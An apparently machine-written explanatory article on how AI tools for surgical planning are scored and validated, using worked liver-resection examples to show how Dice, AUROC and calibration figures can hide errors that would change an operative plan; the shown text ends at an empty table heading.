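# AI decision support in surgical planning: why accuracy on one task does not show that an operation will be safe

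## What do AI tools do when an operation is planned?

Surgical planning is the work a team does between the first suspicion that a patient may need an operation and the first incision. AI decision support is software that helps with this work. It is usually a machine-learning model, which developers fit to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as decision support only if it could inform a specific choice a clinician has to make, such as whether to operate or which procedure to use. Each year, surgeons worldwide perform about 310 million major operations, and about 4.2 million people die within 30 days of surgery, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* (Ahmed, Othman and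 colleagues, 2025).

Nearly every AI tool for surgical planning does a subtask, which is one bounded job such as outlining a tumour or predicting the chance of death within 30 days, and developers test the tool on that job. The patient needs whole-case safety, an acceptably low risk of avoidable harm from the decision to operate through to recovery. A good score on a subtask is some evidence of whole-case safety, but it is hard to work out how much.

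### The decisions in a surgical plan

Planning an operation involves six tasks. The team establishes the diagnosis and the stage (what the disease is and how far it has spread). It decides whether to operate, given the alternatives and the patient's wishes, and chooses a procedure. Surgeons and radiologists map the anatomy from scans. The team also prepares the patient, for instance by treating anaemia, and tries to anticipate complications, so that an intensive-care bed is free for someone who will probably need one.

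The planning steps do not follow a fixed order. An awkwardly placed vessel can make clinicians reconsider the choice of procedure, and plans change late. *The influence of AI on surgical and ablative treatments* (van der Velden, Knapen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians reported high certainty (84%) about their intended treatment, yet the plan changed in 36% of cases after a meeting of several specialties. Of those changes, 72% were major.

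Five kinds of tool inform these decisions. Diagnosis and staging tools take a scan and return a category or a probability. For example, one model for pancreatic cancer uses CT to measure how far the tumour involves nearby blood vessels, then classifies the tumour as resectable (removable by surgery) or locally advanced. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway* (Efstathiou, Charitaki and colleagues, 2025) reports high agreement between this model and expert assessment. The model's output could help identify which patients can go straight to surgery and which need drug treatment first.

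Risk predictions can inform the decision whether to operate and the preparations for complications. With the POTTER calculator for emergency surgery, a clinician enters details of the patient's condition and gets the probability of death within 30 days and the probabilities of particular complications. Other risk models use data already in the hospital record, so clinicians don't have to enter it.

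Segmentation software does the mapping by labelling every point in a CT or MRI scan (as liver, tumour, vein and so on). A computer can then use the labels to build a 3D model and calculate volumes. Labelling a scan by hand often took radiologists hours. In one liver study that Efstathiou and colleagues reviewed, a deep-learning algorithm cut the processing time by about 94%. Segmentation can also help with preparing a patient. *Artificial intelligence-enabled clinical decision support systems in preadmission testing* (Chinn, Nemeh and Chinn, 2026) describes a tool that outlines muscle on the CT scans of people facing repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm. Within seconds, it returns an index of muscle loss, a marker of frailty.

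Surgeons, mostly in orthopaedics, use implant templating to predict which implant sizes they will need. For a hip replacement, the traditional method is to lay outlines of the cup and stem over a flat X-ray. AI planning software predicts the size of each part from a 3D reconstruction. The meta-analysis *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning* found these predictions more accurate than flat templating for both parts, but all the studies came from China, and it did not directly assess whether patients had better outcomes.

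Recommending a treatment is the planning task closest to the surgeon's own judgement. *AI Is “Rewiring” Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support* (Peregrin, 2026) describes a platform that researchers at the Cleveland Clinic built to guide the choice of treatment for each new spine patient. It is based on laboratory results, imaging and other data from more than 55,000 operations. Among 3,000 patients who had a lumbar laminectomy (removal of bone at the back of a vertebra to free the nerves), more than half improved meaningfully. Modelling suggested that AI-guided decisions could raise this share above 75%, but this projection has not yet been confirmed in patients.

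General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also make recommendations. They take a written account of the case and produce written advice. One study in the review by Alghoul and colleagues found that such a model followed colorectal surgery guidelines about as closely as clinicians did.

### The case: removing the right side of the liver

For example, a patient may have colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, the most common site for its metastases. Surgically removing the tumours remains the standard treatment with a chance of cure. Surgeons divide the liver into eight numbered parts, the Couinaud segments, according to its internal vessels and bile ducts. This patient's known metastases are in segments 5 to 8, which make up the right side, and the proposed operation is a right hemihepatectomy, the removal of all four. The planners want to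 remove the whole tumour with a safe margin, but they also have to spare critical vessels and leave enough liver to keep the patient alive (Rakshit, Rothert and colleagues, 2026, *Couinaud segment-aware deep learning on point clouds for major liver resection planning*).

The team has five jobs. It must find every lesion, because a small one on the left could mean a different operation or none at all. It must also outline the liver and its vessels, and use the outlines to calculate the future liver remnant, the share of the liver that will stay in the body. It then estimates the risk that this remnant will fail and chooses where to cut.

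Surgeons can do the volume calculation by hand. In *Making room for radicality*, a case report about a patient with bile duct cancer, the surgeons outlined the liver on CT slices 5 mm apart and counted all the working tissue to the left of the middle hepatic vein, excluding the major vessels and bile ducts. They divided this volume by a total liver volume estimated from body size, which gave a remnant of 34%. A team that measured the total by outlining the whole liver could have reached a different percentage for the same patient.

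Suppose the patient with metastases has a total liver volume of 1,500 ml, and the left side, which would remain after the operation, measures 480 ml. The remnant is then 32% of the liver. Whether this is enough depends on the state of the tissue. According to the review *How to Integrate Surgery into the Multidisciplinary Treatment*, surgeons can safely remove up to 75% of a liver without cirrhosis (advanced scarring), but should leave at least 30–35% after chemotherapy and about 40% in a patient with cirrhosis. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures After Liver Resection* reports that its centre requires 40% after extensive chemotherapy. If the patient has had a long course of chemotherapy, 32% is borderline by the review's range and too little by the centre's rule. The usual remedy is portal vein embolisation, in which a radiologist blocks the vein that feeds the right side so that the left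 side grows before the operation.

The calculation matters because liver failure follows 9–30% of extended resections (those that go beyond one side of the liver) and is a major determinant of death after surgery, according to *Technological Advances in Pre-Operative Planning*. Volume is only a proxy for function. For patients with previous chemotherapy or underlying liver disease, the Italian position paper *Liver hypertrophy techniques* supports testing liver function as well as measuring volume.

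### How developers score each job

Developers score a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. The standard for an outline is usually an expert's outline of the same scan, and the standard for a risk prediction is what later happened to the patient.

The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical outlines. If an expert outlines a tumour at 10 ml, the tool outlines it at 8 ml, and 7.2 ml lies inside both, the score is 14.4/18, or 0.80. Scores are high for whole organs. Rakshit and colleagues used open-source software whose underlying network had reached 0.99 for the liver and 0.92 for its segments. Scores are lower for tumours, especially small ones. In a study from MD Anderson Cancer Center that van der Velden and colleagues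 summarise, the best network scored 0.74 on lesions at least 15 mm across and 0.16 on smaller ones. It detected 98% of the larger lesions and 23% of the smaller ones.

Researchers usually judge risk models by discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have an event above those who do not. They measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all possible pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, the AUROC is the share in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk. If two patients who went into liver failure had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three who did not had 20%, 8% and 5%, the ranking is right in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Efstathiou and colleagues report that in one study of about 300 pancreatic operations, a machine-learning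 model reached about 0.80 for predicting a leak of pancreatic fluid, compared with about 0.56 for the conventional score.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83, even though the patient at 30% now appears to be at 15%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a tool gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 should have the event. If 40 do, the tool has estimated their risk at half its true level. When researchers tested POTTER on 4,171 further emergency patients, its AUROC was 0.93, and Ahmed and colleagues describe its calibration as excellent.

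For the liver case, the jobs and their answer keys look like this:

| Job | Tool's output | Usual reference standard | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lesions | Location and outline of each tumour | Expert reading of the scan | Share of lesions detected, Dice score |
| Outline liver and vessels | Labelled 3D model | Expert's outline | Dice score |
| Calculate the remnant | Volume in ml or per cent | Volume from an expert's outline | Difference between the two volumes |
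| Estimate the risk of liver failure | Probability | Whether the patient's liver failed | AUROC, calibration |
| Choose where to cut | Region to remove | Region that clinicians marked | Dice score |

Only the fourth row uses an outcome in the patient. The last row differs from the others because two good surgeons can cut the same liver differently. Rakshit and colleagues trained a network on 50 hemihepatectomy cases from Mainz, in which clinicians had marked by hand the part to remove. They tested it on 15 more cases from Mainz and on 30 patients from elsewhere with colorectal metastases. The best version had a mean F1-score (another name for the Dice score) of 0.87 on the Mainz cases and 0.80 on the outside cases. In the outside cases, its plans would have left 52% of the liver on average, compared with 43% for the reference plans, so the network marked too little for removal. Even a perfect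 score would have shown only that the network agreed with the marked plans, and the study did not test whether surgeons could operate safely using the network's plans.

### What hospitals use and what is still research

Hospitals already use some of these tools. Ahmed and colleagues describe an automated risk model at 20 US hospitals that flagged 13% of 1.25 million surgical patients. The flagged patients accounted for 52% of the deaths that followed, so nearly half the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Preoperative Planning in Surgery* (Alsairefi, Alawadhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals in Britain's National Health Service have added a risk tool to the software that tracks patients on waiting lists. Peregrin reports that spine specialists use automated measurements of alignment and deformity. Liver teams calculate volumes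 by hand or with software, depending on what their hospital has.

Efstathiou and colleagues place most AI tools for liver and pancreatic surgery at the developmental or experimental stage. These include networks that propose a resection and models that predict liver failure from CT images. *Radiomics Beyond Radiology* reports that most of the liver failure models lack external validation (a test on patients from places or periods not used to build the model). Language models have progressed to a randomised crossover trial in perioperative medicine, which Chinn and colleagues include in their review.

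Most of the evidence is retrospective. Researchers ran the tool on the records of patients who had already been treated, so no clinician could act on its output. Van der Velden and colleagues found 13 studies of AI in surgery or heat treatment for colorectal liver metastases. All were retrospective, and 11 were single-centre studies. The review by Efstathiou and colleagues included 38 studies of liver, bile duct and pancreatic surgery, two of which were randomised trials. Chinn and colleagues examined 51 primary studies of preoperative tools and found mainly retrospective, single-centre work, often with no calibration figures. The reviews cover overlapping topics, so their counts cannot be added together.

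Alghoul and colleagues, whose review appeared in September 2026, rate preoperative tools "moderate" in readiness, ahead of tools for use during or after surgery. They warn that the label is relative and does not mean the tools are ready for routine use. Their review drew on 55 sources, of which 47 were reviews and 8 were original studies. Two of the original studies reported external validation, and four had prospective evidence, gathered by following patients forward in time. The evidence is thin partly because they discarded 2,124 of 2,900 records as insufficiently relevant before formal screening began. The scoping review *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, which covered only prospective work across surgical care, found 19 studies, 8 of them randomised. Few of those took place outside controlled research settings. Most of the literature that Alghoul and colleagues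 mapped examines only the prediction, and comparatively few studies examined how the output affected a clinician's choice of treatment or operative plan.

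## How is a planning tool validated?

Validating a planning tool means checking whether it performs as well on new patients as it did on the patients whose data was used to build it. Validation has five stages: internal testing, external validation, a silent trial, early supervised use and a comparative trial. Each stage supports a different claim, so calling a tool "validated" means little without naming the stage.

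A Danish model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within a year of colorectal cancer surgery has gone through most stages of validation. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, its developers built it from the registry records of 18,403 patients, tested it on 806 others, and then used it to plan the care of 194.

### The five stages

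For internal testing, developers set aside some of their own patient records, often 20% or 30%, fit the model to the rest, and then test it on the records they set aside. Another method, bootstrapping, uses all the records. *Risk Stratification of Patients Being Considered for Open Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair*, which describes a score for surgery on the main artery of the abdomen, used 400 bootstrap samples. For each sample, the developers draw patients at random from the records, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the model to the sample and compare its performance there with its performance on the full records. The average difference estimates how much the original result overstates the model's performance, and the developers subtract it from that result.

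Internal testing uses the same hospitals, coding habits and outcome definition as the model's development. Developers measure discrimination and, in better studies, calibration. A good result supports the claim that the model learned a pattern common to patients of this kind and did not just memorise its examples, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform at any other hospital.

Even the claim that a tool does one task well depends on how its performance is measured. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Postoperative Interventions* (2026), Shukla, Fodor and colleagues used a public database of 131,000 operations to predict which patients would need life support afterwards. Their models also used vital signs from the operation itself, so they are not purely planning tools. For ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs or heart, their neural network was right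 in 98.9% of 38,998 test cases. But only about 0.17% of patients needed ECMO, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right about 99.8% of the time.

The paper also gives a positive predictive value of 0.99, meaning that 99 of every 100 flagged patients needed ECMO. This does not fit its other figures. At a rate of 0.17%, about 66 test patients needed ECMO, and the network made 429 errors. If it caught 99% of those patients, as the paper reports, nearly all the errors were false alarms and only about one flag in eight was correct.

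External validation tests an unchanged tool on different patients. The aortic study includes two tests that are easy to confuse. In the first, the researchers refitted their model to earlier years and tested it on recent ones, then did the reverse. This checks the method of building the model, because each refit produces a new model. In the second, they tested the finished score, with its weights unchanged, on a separate American database of operations from 2014 to 2024. Only the second test evaluates the score that a surgeon would use. A good result supports the claim that the tool works beyond the place or period it came from, at least for patients like those in the new data.

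Performance often drops at this stage. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* describes models that researchers trained on data from older patients at four centres and tested at a fifth. The AUROC fell from 0.78 internally to 0.74 at the fifth centre for kidney injury, and from about 0.73 to 0.70 for delirium. The best-known drop involved the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool for hospital patients rather than a surgical planning tool. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested an early version and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported.

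External validation usually relies on old records, which can contain facts that nobody knew before the operation. Ergin, Ergin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, tested a calculator that needs the code of the planned procedure. They point out that the codes in their records do not show which operation the surgeon had planned. For example, if a surgeon plans to join the bowel but makes a stoma instead, the record shows the stoma.

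A silent trial removes this advantage. The hospital runs a fixed version of the tool on live cases, with whatever data exist at that moment, and hides the output from everyone who treats the patient so that it cannot affect care. The team measures how often the tool returns an answer in time, how often data are missing, and how well the predictions match what happens. A good result supports the claim that the tool works on this hospital's live data. This is also the last stage at which the tool cannot change the outcomes used to check its predictions. In later stages, clinicians may act on a correct warning and prevent the complication, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

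In early supervised use, a small group of clinicians sees the output and may act on it or overrule it. The team decides beforehand which version it will use, for which patients, and how clinicians should respond to each output. In Denmark, the model sorted the 194 patients into four risk groups, and each group received its own package of care around the operation. At this stage, the team mainly studies whether clinicians look at the output, how often they override it, and what goes wrong. A good result is evidence that this team can use the tool as intended without obvious harm.

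The Danish group had fewer severe complications than patients who had received standard care (19.1% against 28.0%). This does not establish that patients benefit from the tool, because they were not randomly assigned and other things may have changed between the two periods. The University of Copenhagen's headline, *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025), attributes the difference to the tool, which the study design does not justify.

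A comparative trial tests care with the tool against care without it, ideally with random assignment. Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC trial* describes a randomised trial in hospitals across all five Danish regions. The tool and the care protocol should stay fixed throughout, and the investigators measure patient outcomes. A good result supports the claim that using the tool in this way led to better outcomes than the alternative. That claim covers the tool and the care protocol together. If the benefit comes from extra care for high-risk patients, a simpler way of identifying those patients might work as well.

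The claim also applies only to the version the investigators tested. Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, propose a trial in which hospitals start using the MySurgeryRisk model one after another. They would retrain the model every 12 months and leave its prediction logic unchanged in between. After the first retraining, the trial's result would, strictly speaking, apply to an older model.

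### How a risk model can rank patients correctly and still be wrong

A model can rank patients correctly by risk (good discrimination) and still predict the wrong risks (poor calibration). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts 1,000 patients facing an operation into three groups, and a software error then doubles every patient's predicted odds. The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% risk is odds of 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or a 40% risk.

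| Group | Patients | Patients who have the complication | Original prediction | Prediction with doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 25 | 5% | 9.5% |
| Medium risk | 300 | 30 | 10% | 18.2% |
| High risk | 200 | 50 | 25% | 40% |

The original model predicts 105 complications, and 105 occur. The faulty version predicts about 182. Both rank the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is 0.69 in both cases (counting ties as half). If the hospital books an intensive-care bed for anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, it will book 200 beds with the original model and 500 with the faulty one. The extra 300 are for patients whose real risk is 10%.

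Researchers describe such errors with two numbers, calculated by comparing the logarithm of the predicted odds (the log-odds) with the actual outcomes. The calibration slope is 1 if the predictions are spread correctly and less than 1 if they are too extreme. The intercept is 0 if the predictions are correct on average and negative if they are too high. In the example, the slope is still 1 and the intercept is −0.69 (minus the natural logarithm of 2), so subtracting 0.69 from every patient's log-odds would correct the predictions.

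*Independent external validation of the foramen magnum meningioma risk score* tested a score for surgery on tumours at the base of the skull and found that it failed on both calibration measures, with a slope of 0.23 and an intercept of −0.90. In the highest-risk group, the score predicted a complication in 96.4% of patients, but only 42.9% had one. A surgeon who quoted the score would have told these patients that a complication was almost certain. Applying the slope and intercept to a prediction of 96.4% gives about 46%, which is fairly close to the observed rate. The score was also weak at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.64 and a margin of error that included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

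Some studies rely on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, but almost any tool scores low when the event is rare. If 2% of patients have a complication, a tool that predicts zero risk for everyone scores 0.02. *Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* reports the same score, 0.02, for the SpineSage calculator on serious complications and describes this as proficient calibration. The same study found that the predicted rate of these complications differed substantially from the actual rate, and that the calculator ranked patients' risk poorly.

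### Two risk calculators on new patients

The risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons' quality programme, ACS NSQIP, is standard in many hospitals. Ren and colleagues report that clinicians in design sessions for MySurgeryRisk said it was the one they used most. A surgeon enters the code of the planned procedure and about 20 facts about the patient, and the calculator estimates the risk of death and of various complications within 30 days.

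Ergin and colleagues ran the April 2026 version on 198 patients who had emergency surgery for colorectal cancer at one hospital in Istanbul between 2020 and 2024. Some of their results were:

| Outcome | AUROC | Patients predicted to have it | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.88 | 24.3 | 25 |
| Pneumonia | 0.77 | 14.4 | 50 |
| Infection at the surgical site | 0.54 | 25.4 | 80 |
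| Ileus (the bowel stops moving) | 0.58 | 72.3 | 67 |
| Discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility | 0.64 | 55.7 | 4 |

The result for death looks excellent, but with only 25 deaths, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or 50% higher than predicted. For pneumonia, the calculator ranked patients reasonably well, but the predicted risk was less than a third of the observed rate. For ileus, the predicted total was about right, but the calculator barely distinguished patients who would develop it from those who would not. For surgical site infections, both the ranking and the predicted total were poor. No single figure could summarize these results, and a surgeon who read only the AUROC for death would be misled about the other complications.

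Part of the gap may have causes other than the calculator. The researchers took complications from the clinicians' routine diagnoses, which may not match the programme's strict definitions, so the hospital may have counted more cases as pneumonia than the programme would have. Discharge to a nursing facility also depends heavily on whether there is one nearby. These are good reasons not to call the calculator bad in general, but a patient in that hospital would still have seen a risk of pneumonia far below the rate at which its doctors diagnosed it.

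The POTTER calculator has a similar weakness. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for postoperative surgical site infection prediction* lists external AUROCs for infection ranging from 0.55 to 0.80.

MySurgeryRisk, a much larger project, calculates risks automatically from the hospital record. Ren and colleagues used data on 508,097 hospital stays at 14 institutions in Florida. They built the models on the earliest 70%, adjusted the calibration on the next 10%, and tested on the most recent 20%. The AUROC was 0.95 for death in hospital and between 0.92 and 0.94 for intensive care, ventilation and kidney injury. Predicted risks were close to observed rates up to about 40%, but the models overestimated the highest risks of death and ventilation.

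These are strong results, but even with an AUROC of 0.95, most of the model's warnings were false. In the test data, 797 deaths followed 97,532 operations. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 91% of the patients who died and 16% of those who survived. It therefore flagged about 16,200 cases, of which about 725 ended in death, or about 21 false flags for every correct one. This may be acceptable if a flag leads to a nutrition consultation, but not if it leads someone to cancel an operation.

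The paper is also inconsistent about which stage of validation it has reached. It claims in its discussion to provide the "robust, external validation" that surgeons need, but lists the lack of external validation among its limitations. The test patients came from later years in the same network of hospitals, so the test was external only in time. The comparison with the earlier, single-hospital version (AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91) is not quite fair, because the older models predicted ventilation for more than 48 hours, while the new ones predict any ventilation after surgery.

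### How the success criterion decides the headline in templating

The measured accuracy of implant templating depends on which predictions count as correct. Knee implants come in a series of sizes, and researchers can require the exact size or accept a prediction within one size of it. In *Reliability of artificial intelligence in predicting total knee arthroplasty component sizes*, Salman, Khatkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed four studies. For the femoral component, which covers the end of the thigh bone, they reported an accuracy of 88.3% to 99.7% within one size. Exact-size accuracy in the review ranged from about 41% to 82%. The model with 88.3% accuracy within one size predicted the exact size for only 42.2% of patients.

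Studies define a correct prediction differently. *A deep learning based automatic two-dimensional digital templating model for total knee* calls a prediction "accurate" if it is within one size and "exact" if it matches. Riechelmann, Lettner and colleagues (2023) studied conventional templating without AI in *Imprecise prediction of implant sizes with preoperative 2D digital templating in total*, and called a plan exact only if both the femoral and the tibial size were right. If a tool gets 78% of femoral sizes and 80% of tibial sizes right, and the errors are unrelated, it gets both right in only 62% of patients.

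Whether an AI outperforms surgeons can depend on the criterion. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning of the Knee* describes a comparison in which a model and experienced surgeons performed almost equally when predictions within one size of the implant counted as correct. When only the exact size counted, the model's agreement with the implants was more than 22% higher than the surgeons'.

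The right criterion depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. If staff will bring three neighbouring sizes into the operating theatre, being within one size is good enough. If the hospital wants to save money by preparing only one, it needs the exact size, and an accuracy of 42% is poor. This may be worse than conventional planning. *3D imaging‐based AI models outperform demographic models and excel in tibial sizing* cites mismatches in up to 48% of femoral components with ordinary digital templating, compared with 58% for that model, although the patients were different.

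For hip replacements, the comparison with conventional templating is more favourable to AI. *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty* (Taghavi, Salmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of predicting the exact stem size were 3.27 times as high with AI planning as with flat templating. If flat templating predicts the exact size for 40% of patients, AI planning would do so for about 69%. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning for total hip* (Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar figure, 3.28, but this adds little evidence because all eight of its studies appear to be among the 15 that Taghavi and colleagues used. All 15 came from China, and 13 tested the same product.

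The reference standard is also a problem because it is the size that the surgeon implanted. A surgeon who has seen the AI plan may prefer the planned size when two sizes would fit, which would make the plan look more accurate than it was.

### How much of the evidence is at risk of bias

A study is at risk of bias if its design could push the result away from the truth. In *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) assessed 103 machine-learning studies found by August 2023. They used PROBAST, which covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and rated 90% at high or unclear risk of bias. Common faults included too few events for the number of predictors, unclear checks for overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training data) and vague accounts of how researchers had selected patients. About 13% of the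 studies included external validation. Only one, with 68 patients, resembled a randomised trial.

A study's result can still be correct even if the study is rated at high risk of bias. In PROBAST, one bad area is enough to give the whole study that rating, as the newer review *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models* explains. That review, which covers models for complications of colorectal surgery, also rated most studies at high risk, mainly because of their analysis. Researchers handled missing data badly, did not check calibration or did too little external validation. These faults matter a lot for a tool that gives patients their risk as a percentage.

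Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, applied a stricter criterion to studies of joint replacement and found that 27 of 150 (18%) had tested a frozen model on patients from elsewhere. Twelve of the 27 belonged to one commercial planning programme. In eight of the 150, "external validation" meant something else. Among 172 core studies, Yapıcı could confirm that 27 reported calibration and 8 reported an observed benefit to patients or to the work of the hospital. These are minimum figures, and the review was not a formal systematic one. The difference between 13% and 18% is not evidence of progress, because the two reviews covered different fields and counted differently.

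Validation is no more advanced in keyhole and robotic surgery. Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, found 14 studies of decision support and outcome prediction, some of them about decisions during the operation. Eleven were retrospective, and three reported validation at more than one institution.

### What the guidelines ask for

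Researchers have written guidelines for most of these stages, and three of the main ones concern reporting. TRIPOD+AI (2024) applies to studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as one for liver failure after a hemihepatectomy. It calls for researchers to report where the patients came from, how the study defined the predictors and the outcome, how it handled missing data, and how the model performed, including its calibration. STARD-AI (2025) applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of software that looks for liver metastases on CT. It calls for details of the data, the AI system and the reference standard, so that readers can judge whether the comparison was fair.

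DECIDE-AI (2022) is a guideline for reporting early supervised use. It covers who used the tool, what training they had, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and what errors or harms occurred.

PROBAST+AI (2025), the successor to PROBAST, helps readers and reviewers of studies judge the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its evaluation. They can also use it to judge whether a study applies to their own patients. For example, a model for planned surgery can be of little use for emergencies even if its evaluation was flawless.

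Authors do not always follow such guidelines or apply them clearly. Only two of the four knee studies in the review by Salman and colleagues reported using the original TRIPOD. Gorini and colleagues write that they did not formally assess bias, but shortly afterwards they write that they appraised the studies with PROBAST and four similar tools.

Good reporting does not show that a tool is safe. None of the three reporting guidelines sets a minimum AUROC or a maximum calibration error, so a paper can meet every item while describing a tool that no one should use. Ergin and colleagues are open about their methods, their definitions and the limits of their data, which lets a surgeon see that the calculator predicted about 14 cases of pneumonia in a group of patients when 50 occurred.

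## Which dangerous errors can a high accuracy score hide?

A tool can score close to the maximum on its subtask and still make a plan-changing error, one that, if uncorrected, would alter whether, where or how the surgeon operates. Accuracy scores usually reflect the size or number of errors, but the harm depends more on where an error occurs and which patient it affects.

### How a Dice score of 0.97 can change the decision to operate

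For an expert's outline A and a tool's outline B, the Dice score is

2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars stand for volume and A∩B is the overlap.

In an invented example, a patient's liver measures 1,500 ml, and 420 ml, or 28%, would remain after a right hemihepatectomy. The tool outlines the whole liver perfectly but draws the line between the two sides slightly too far to the right. It therefore reports a remnant of 450 ml, or 30%, which includes 30 ml of tissue that the surgeon will remove.

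The Dice score is 1.0 for the whole liver and 840/870, or 0.97, for the remnant. Most developers would be pleased with both. But if the hospital requires a remnant of at least 30% for immediate surgery, the patient qualifies only because the tool overestimates the remnant.

The Dice score also doesn't show whether the tool overestimated or underestimated the volume. If the tool had left out 30 ml instead of adding it, the score would have been 0.96 and the reported remnant 26%. Underestimates can also harm patients, because they can lead a team to block the portal vein on one side when the remnant was already large enough. In a systematic review cited by *Liver hypertrophy techniques*, patients waited an average of 36 days between this procedure and the liver operation. About 20% never had the operation, most often because the tumour had progressed.

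For a true volume V and a Dice score D, the volume the tool measures can be anywhere between V × D/(2 − D) and V × (2 − D)/D. With a true remnant of 420 ml and a Dice score of 0.95, the tool could report 380 to 464 ml, or 25% to 31% of this patient's liver. A surgeon would learn more from the error in percentage points for each patient, and from how often the tool put a patient on the wrong side of the minimum.

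Some studies compare volumes, but a comparison of averages can also hide errors in individual patients. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fully automated assessment of the future liver remnant in a blood-free setting*, trained networks to outline the liver's veins on CT so that software could leave the blood vessels out of the remnant. The review *Advances in Artificial Intelligence‐Based Liver‐Related Semantic Segmentation Techniques and Applications* reports that the resulting volumes did not differ significantly from manual ones (p > 0.99). This suggests that the tool has no large bias on average, but it doesn't show that the tool is right for each patient. If a tool overestimated the volume by 30 ml in half the patients and underestimated it by 30 ml in the other half, the average difference would be zero even though every measurement was wrong.

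Other tools err mostly in one direction. In *Comparison of Manual, Semi-Automatic, and Automatic CT-Based Methods for Liver Volume Segmentation*, one deep-learning method consistently gave larger liver volumes than manual measurement, probably because it drew the boundary farther out. If the software overestimates the remnant and the whole liver by the same proportion, the remnant's percentage of the whole stays correct, but that percentage is too high if the team divides the overestimated remnant by a total estimated from the patient's body size.

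### Which minimum applies to which patient

*Liver hypertrophy techniques*, the Italian position paper from August 2025, recommends a separate minimum remnant for each condition of the liver. The table applies these minimums to the invented patient.

| Condition of the liver | Recommended minimum | True remnant (28%) | Tool's figure (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 25% | Enough | Enough |
| Apparently healthy, but no functional test to exclude disease | 30% | Too small | Enough |
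| After intensive chemotherapy | 35% | Too small | Too small |
| Cholestasis (impaired bile flow) or cirrhosis | 40% | Too small | Too small |

The same 30 ml error changes the plan in only one of the four rows. The patient with colorectal metastases has probably had chemotherapy, so the dangerous error would be one that turned 33% into 35%. A study that reports only the average error can't show how many patients were close enough to their own minimum for an error of that size to change the plan.

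Other recent sources give different limits. *Establishing the Minimum Future Liver Remnant Volume for Safe Hepatectomy* (2026) analysed 1,748 major liver resections for cancer and set the minimum at 30% for normal livers and 50% for impaired ones. The review *Open, laparoscopic, and robotic liver resection for hepatocellular carcinoma* gives approximate ranges of 20–30% for normal livers and up to 40–50% for some diseased ones. A patient with an impaired liver and a 42% remnant could go straight to surgery under the Italian recommendations, but not under the 2026 study's limits.

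How a team measures total liver volume can matter as much as the tool's error. The Italian paper prefers to estimate it from body surface area (1,267.28 × area in square metres − 794.41) because measured totals were smaller than estimated ones in about 60% of patients in one study, and a smaller total makes the remnant look larger. If the invented patient had a surface area of 1.9 m², the formula would give a total of 1,613 ml. The true remnant would then be 26% and the tool's figure 28%, both below the 30% minimum. But researchers have validated the formula only in Western populations.

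Risk rises gradually as the remnant shrinks, without a jump at the threshold, so a two-point error hides only a small increase in risk. In the 2026 study, each additional 10 percentage points of remnant was associated with 39% lower odds of severe liver failure, which implies that the odds at 28% are only about 10% higher than at 30%. The larger loss is the treatment that the patient misses. Blocking the portal vein enlarges the remnant by an average of 38%, which would take this patient's from 420 ml to about 580 ml. Severe liver failure was uncommon in the study, but 26 of the 28 patients who had it died.

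### How a good liver score can hide a missed tumour

In *Automated surgical planning with nnU-Net*, Olthof, Fusaglia and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built to outline the liver, its vessels, its bile ducts and any tumours on MRI. They used scans from 90 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 72 to train the network and 18 to test it. They then used the tool to plan operations for 10 more patients. Staff corrected its outlines by hand, and the researchers compared the two versions.

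| Structure | Mean Dice in 18 test patients (compared with manual outlines) | Mean Dice in 10 later patients (compared with corrected outlines) |
|---|---|---|
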